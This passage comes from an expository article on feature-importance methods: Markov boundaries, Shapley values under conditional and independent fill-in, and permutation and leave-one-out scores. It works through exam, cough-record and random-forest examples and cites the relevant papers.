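Ma and Tourani's first two results imply that the minimum is positive for the target's parents and children and no other features. The boundary also includes any spouses the target has, but Zheng and Raskutti rule spouses out by assuming that the target causes none of the features. In the disease example, their method would drop the allergy.

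In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 rows, each method selected a set of features in repeated runs. The average overlap between two of a method's sets, as a share of all the features in either, was between 0.78 and 0.98 for the minimum and between 0.67 and 0.74 for a method that leaves out one feature at a time.

### Scores for one trained model

The Shapley values discussed so far use a separate model for each subset of features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* describes such a value as a weighted average of leave-one-out scores "across all 2^{d-1} submodels", where d is the number of features.

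With the exam example's four features, the average in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) covers eight comparisons per feature. This average measures how much information a feature carries about the target, not how much a particular model relies on it, so S would still score 0.255 if the exam board's model never received S.

To score the inputs of one trained model, we have to decide what to enter for the inputs we treat as unknown. There are two common choices:

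- **Conditional fill-in** draws the unknown inputs from the values that usually accompany the known ones.
- **Independent fill-in** draws them from their ordinary distribution and ignores the known ones.

The two agree only when the features are mutually independent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out.

Suppose the exam board's model outputs f = A + B + C and never reads S. One student is 2 points above average in each skill and 6 points above average in the other exam. The model's output is therefore 6 points above average, and the scores should divide those 6 points among the features. The average outputs, again relative to the overall average, are:

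| Inputs known | Conditional fill-in | Independent fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| S | 4.50 | 0 |
| one skill | 2 | 2 |
| one skill and S | 4.67 | 2 |
| two skills | 4 | 4 |
| two skills and S | 5 | 4 |
| three skills, with or without S | 6 | 6 |

With conditional fill-in, S gets (4.50 + 2.67 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2.04 points and each skill gets 1.32. S has the highest score even though the model never uses it, because a good result in the other exam suggests strong skills. With independent fill-in, each skill gets 2 points and S gets zero.

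Janzing and colleagues prove the same point with a model that uses only one of two identical columns. Suppose a nurse and a doctor each record whether a patient has a cough, their records always match, and half of all patients have one. The model outputs 1 when the nurse's column records a cough and 0 otherwise, so its output for a patient with a cough is 0.5 above average. Conditional fill-in assigns 0.25 to each column, even though the model doesn't use the doctor's. Independent fill-in assigns all 0.5 to the nurse's column.

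Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, defined their scores by conditional fill-in and used independent fill-in as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right definition, and that more accurate estimates of the conditional version make the explanation worse. Kernel SHAP, a widely used program, uses independent fill-in by default, according to Fonseca and Stoyanovich.

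A non-zero score under independent fill-in proves that the model relies on the feature, but a zero score for one case doesn't prove that the model ignores it. In a linear model, the score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the average, so a student with average skill A would get a zero for A.

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) points out that conditional scores also depend on which unused columns we include in the explanation. If we leave out the doctor's column, the nurse's score doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, although the model is the same. The paper proposes scoring such features as a group, which would give the two cough columns a joint score of 0.5.

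### When each kind of fill-in is useful

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* tests both kinds on real data. One model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years, based on records of 25,535 people. Body mass index isn't among its inputs, but it gets a score under conditional fill-in because it is correlated with them. Such a score could help an auditor notice that a model indirectly depends on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

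For loan applicants, independent fill-in worked better. The experiment ranked each applicant's features by score and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the independent ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear in the log odds of default, and its independent scores are exactly the changes in log odds from replacing each feature with its average.

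Conditional fill-in did better than independent fill-in at finding causes. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a LASSO model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional scores ranked more of the 40 genes near the top, because a gene the model had ignored could still score highly. Using an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, gave a similar benefit with independent fill-in. Training the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

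### Permutation and leave-one-out importance

Three simpler scores measure how much the prediction error rises when a feature's information disappears:

- **Permutation importance** shuffles the feature's column and runs the same model again.
- **Conditional permutation importance** replaces each value with a random one drawn from the distribution of that feature given all the others.
- **Leave-one-covariate-out importance** trains a new model without the feature.

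For the exam board's model, as shares of the variance of T, the scores are:

| Feature | Permutation | Conditional permutation | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| each skill | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three separate the boundary from S here, but only because this model ignores S and uses the skills correctly. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, work out what each score shows about the target in general:

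| Score | If it isn't zero | If it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | the feature is informative on its own, provided it is independent of the other features given the target | the feature is uninformative on its own, provided it is also independent of the other features to begin with and the model is optimal for logarithmic loss |
| Conditional permutation | the feature is informative given all the others, whatever the model | the feature is uninformative given all the others, provided the model is optimal for logarithmic loss |
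| Leave-one-out | the feature is informative given all the others, provided both models are optimal for squared error or logarithmic loss | the feature is uninformative given all the others, provided both models are optimal for logarithmic loss |

A feature that is informative given all the others is strongly relevant, so it belongs to every boundary. Conditional permutation and leave-one-out importance can therefore indicate boundary membership. Ordinary permutation importance doesn't indicate membership, though a non-zero score means that the model relies on the feature.

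Suppose a feature is uninformative about the target given all the others. Conditional permutation replaces its values with new ones drawn from its distribution given the others, which leaves the joint distribution of the features and the target unchanged. Every model then has the same expected error before and after, so the score is zero. A non-zero score therefore shows that the feature is in the boundary and that the model relies on it. In practice, this conclusion requires a good estimate of the feature's distribution given the others.

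A zero importance score is harder to interpret, because a feature in a Markov boundary can score zero. Under squared error, the bus route to the airport would score zero on leave-one-out importance because it changes only the variance of the travel time. If the nurse's and doctor's cough columns are identical, both score zero on leave-one-out and conditional permutation importance, yet every boundary contains one of them.

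Ewald and colleagues show how permutation importance can mislead. They trained a linear model on data with two nearly identical columns, X₁ and X₂, both unrelated to the target. The model included the term 0.36X₁ − 0.36X₂, which almost cancels in real records. Shuffling either column stopped the cancellation and raised the error, so both columns appeared important.

### The scores in practice

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish three things that an importance score can describe: one trained model, a learning algorithm whose models vary with the training data, or the data-generating process. The last requires a model close to the best possible one. Their software example shows what happens when the model falls short. The target is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise, x₂ is correlated with x₁, and x₄ is unrelated to everything. The boundary is therefore {x₁, x₃}. Using random forests,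 they obtained:

| Feature | Permutation | Conditional permutation | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6.67 | 3.06 | 0.753 |
| x₂ | 0.152 | 0.0036 (not significant) | 0.0023 (significant) |
| x₃ | 1.82 | 1.87 | 0.498 |
| x₄ | 0.00002 | 0.0001 (not significant) | 0.0041 (significant) |

The permutation score for x₂ is a fair description of the forest, which uses x₂ as a partial substitute for x₁. Conditional permutation correctly identifies the boundary. Leave-one-out importance attributes a tiny but highly significant effect to x₄ (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³³).

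The likely reason is a default setting. At each split, this type of forest considers a random subset of the columns. The subset's size is the square root of the total number of columns, rounded down, so the forest considers two columns out of four but only one out of three. Removing even a useless column therefore changes how well the forest learns, which violates the assumption that both models are optimal.

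The opposite mistake is to overlook a boundary member with a small score. In another part of the example from Ewald and colleagues, the target is X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ plus noise, and X₃ is almost a copy of X₄. X₄ and X₅ both affect the target directly, so each is informative given all the other features, but the paper lists only X₅. With perfect models, X₄'s leave-one-out score would be only about 1% of X₅'s, because X₃ provides nearly all the same information.

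### Choosing between a set and scores

One advantage of the boundary is that its definition fixes its size. A list of Shapley values has no natural cut-off, so people often report the top five features, as Minn did for SHAP and LIME when comparing them with LaPLACE. Such a list contains five features even if the target depends on only two. In the exam example, any cut-off that keeps all three skills also keeps S. An estimated boundary still depends on a threshold, such as the significance level of the independence tests, but that threshold limits a specific kind of error.

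Unlike boundary membership, importance scores show how much each feature matters, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether a test is worth its price. The hospital can get such scores by estimating the boundary and then leaving out one member at a time. This avoids training a model for every subset of features, which calculating exact Shapley values from refitted models would require. With 20 features, that would be about a million models.

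Scores can also describe a trained model directly, even for a single case. A search for the boundary of Ŷ identifies the model's inputs as a group, but it doesn't show, for example, that skill A added 2 points to one student's predicted result. Someone who wants that number should use independent fill-in and check that the model behaves sensibly on the unusual input combinations it creates.
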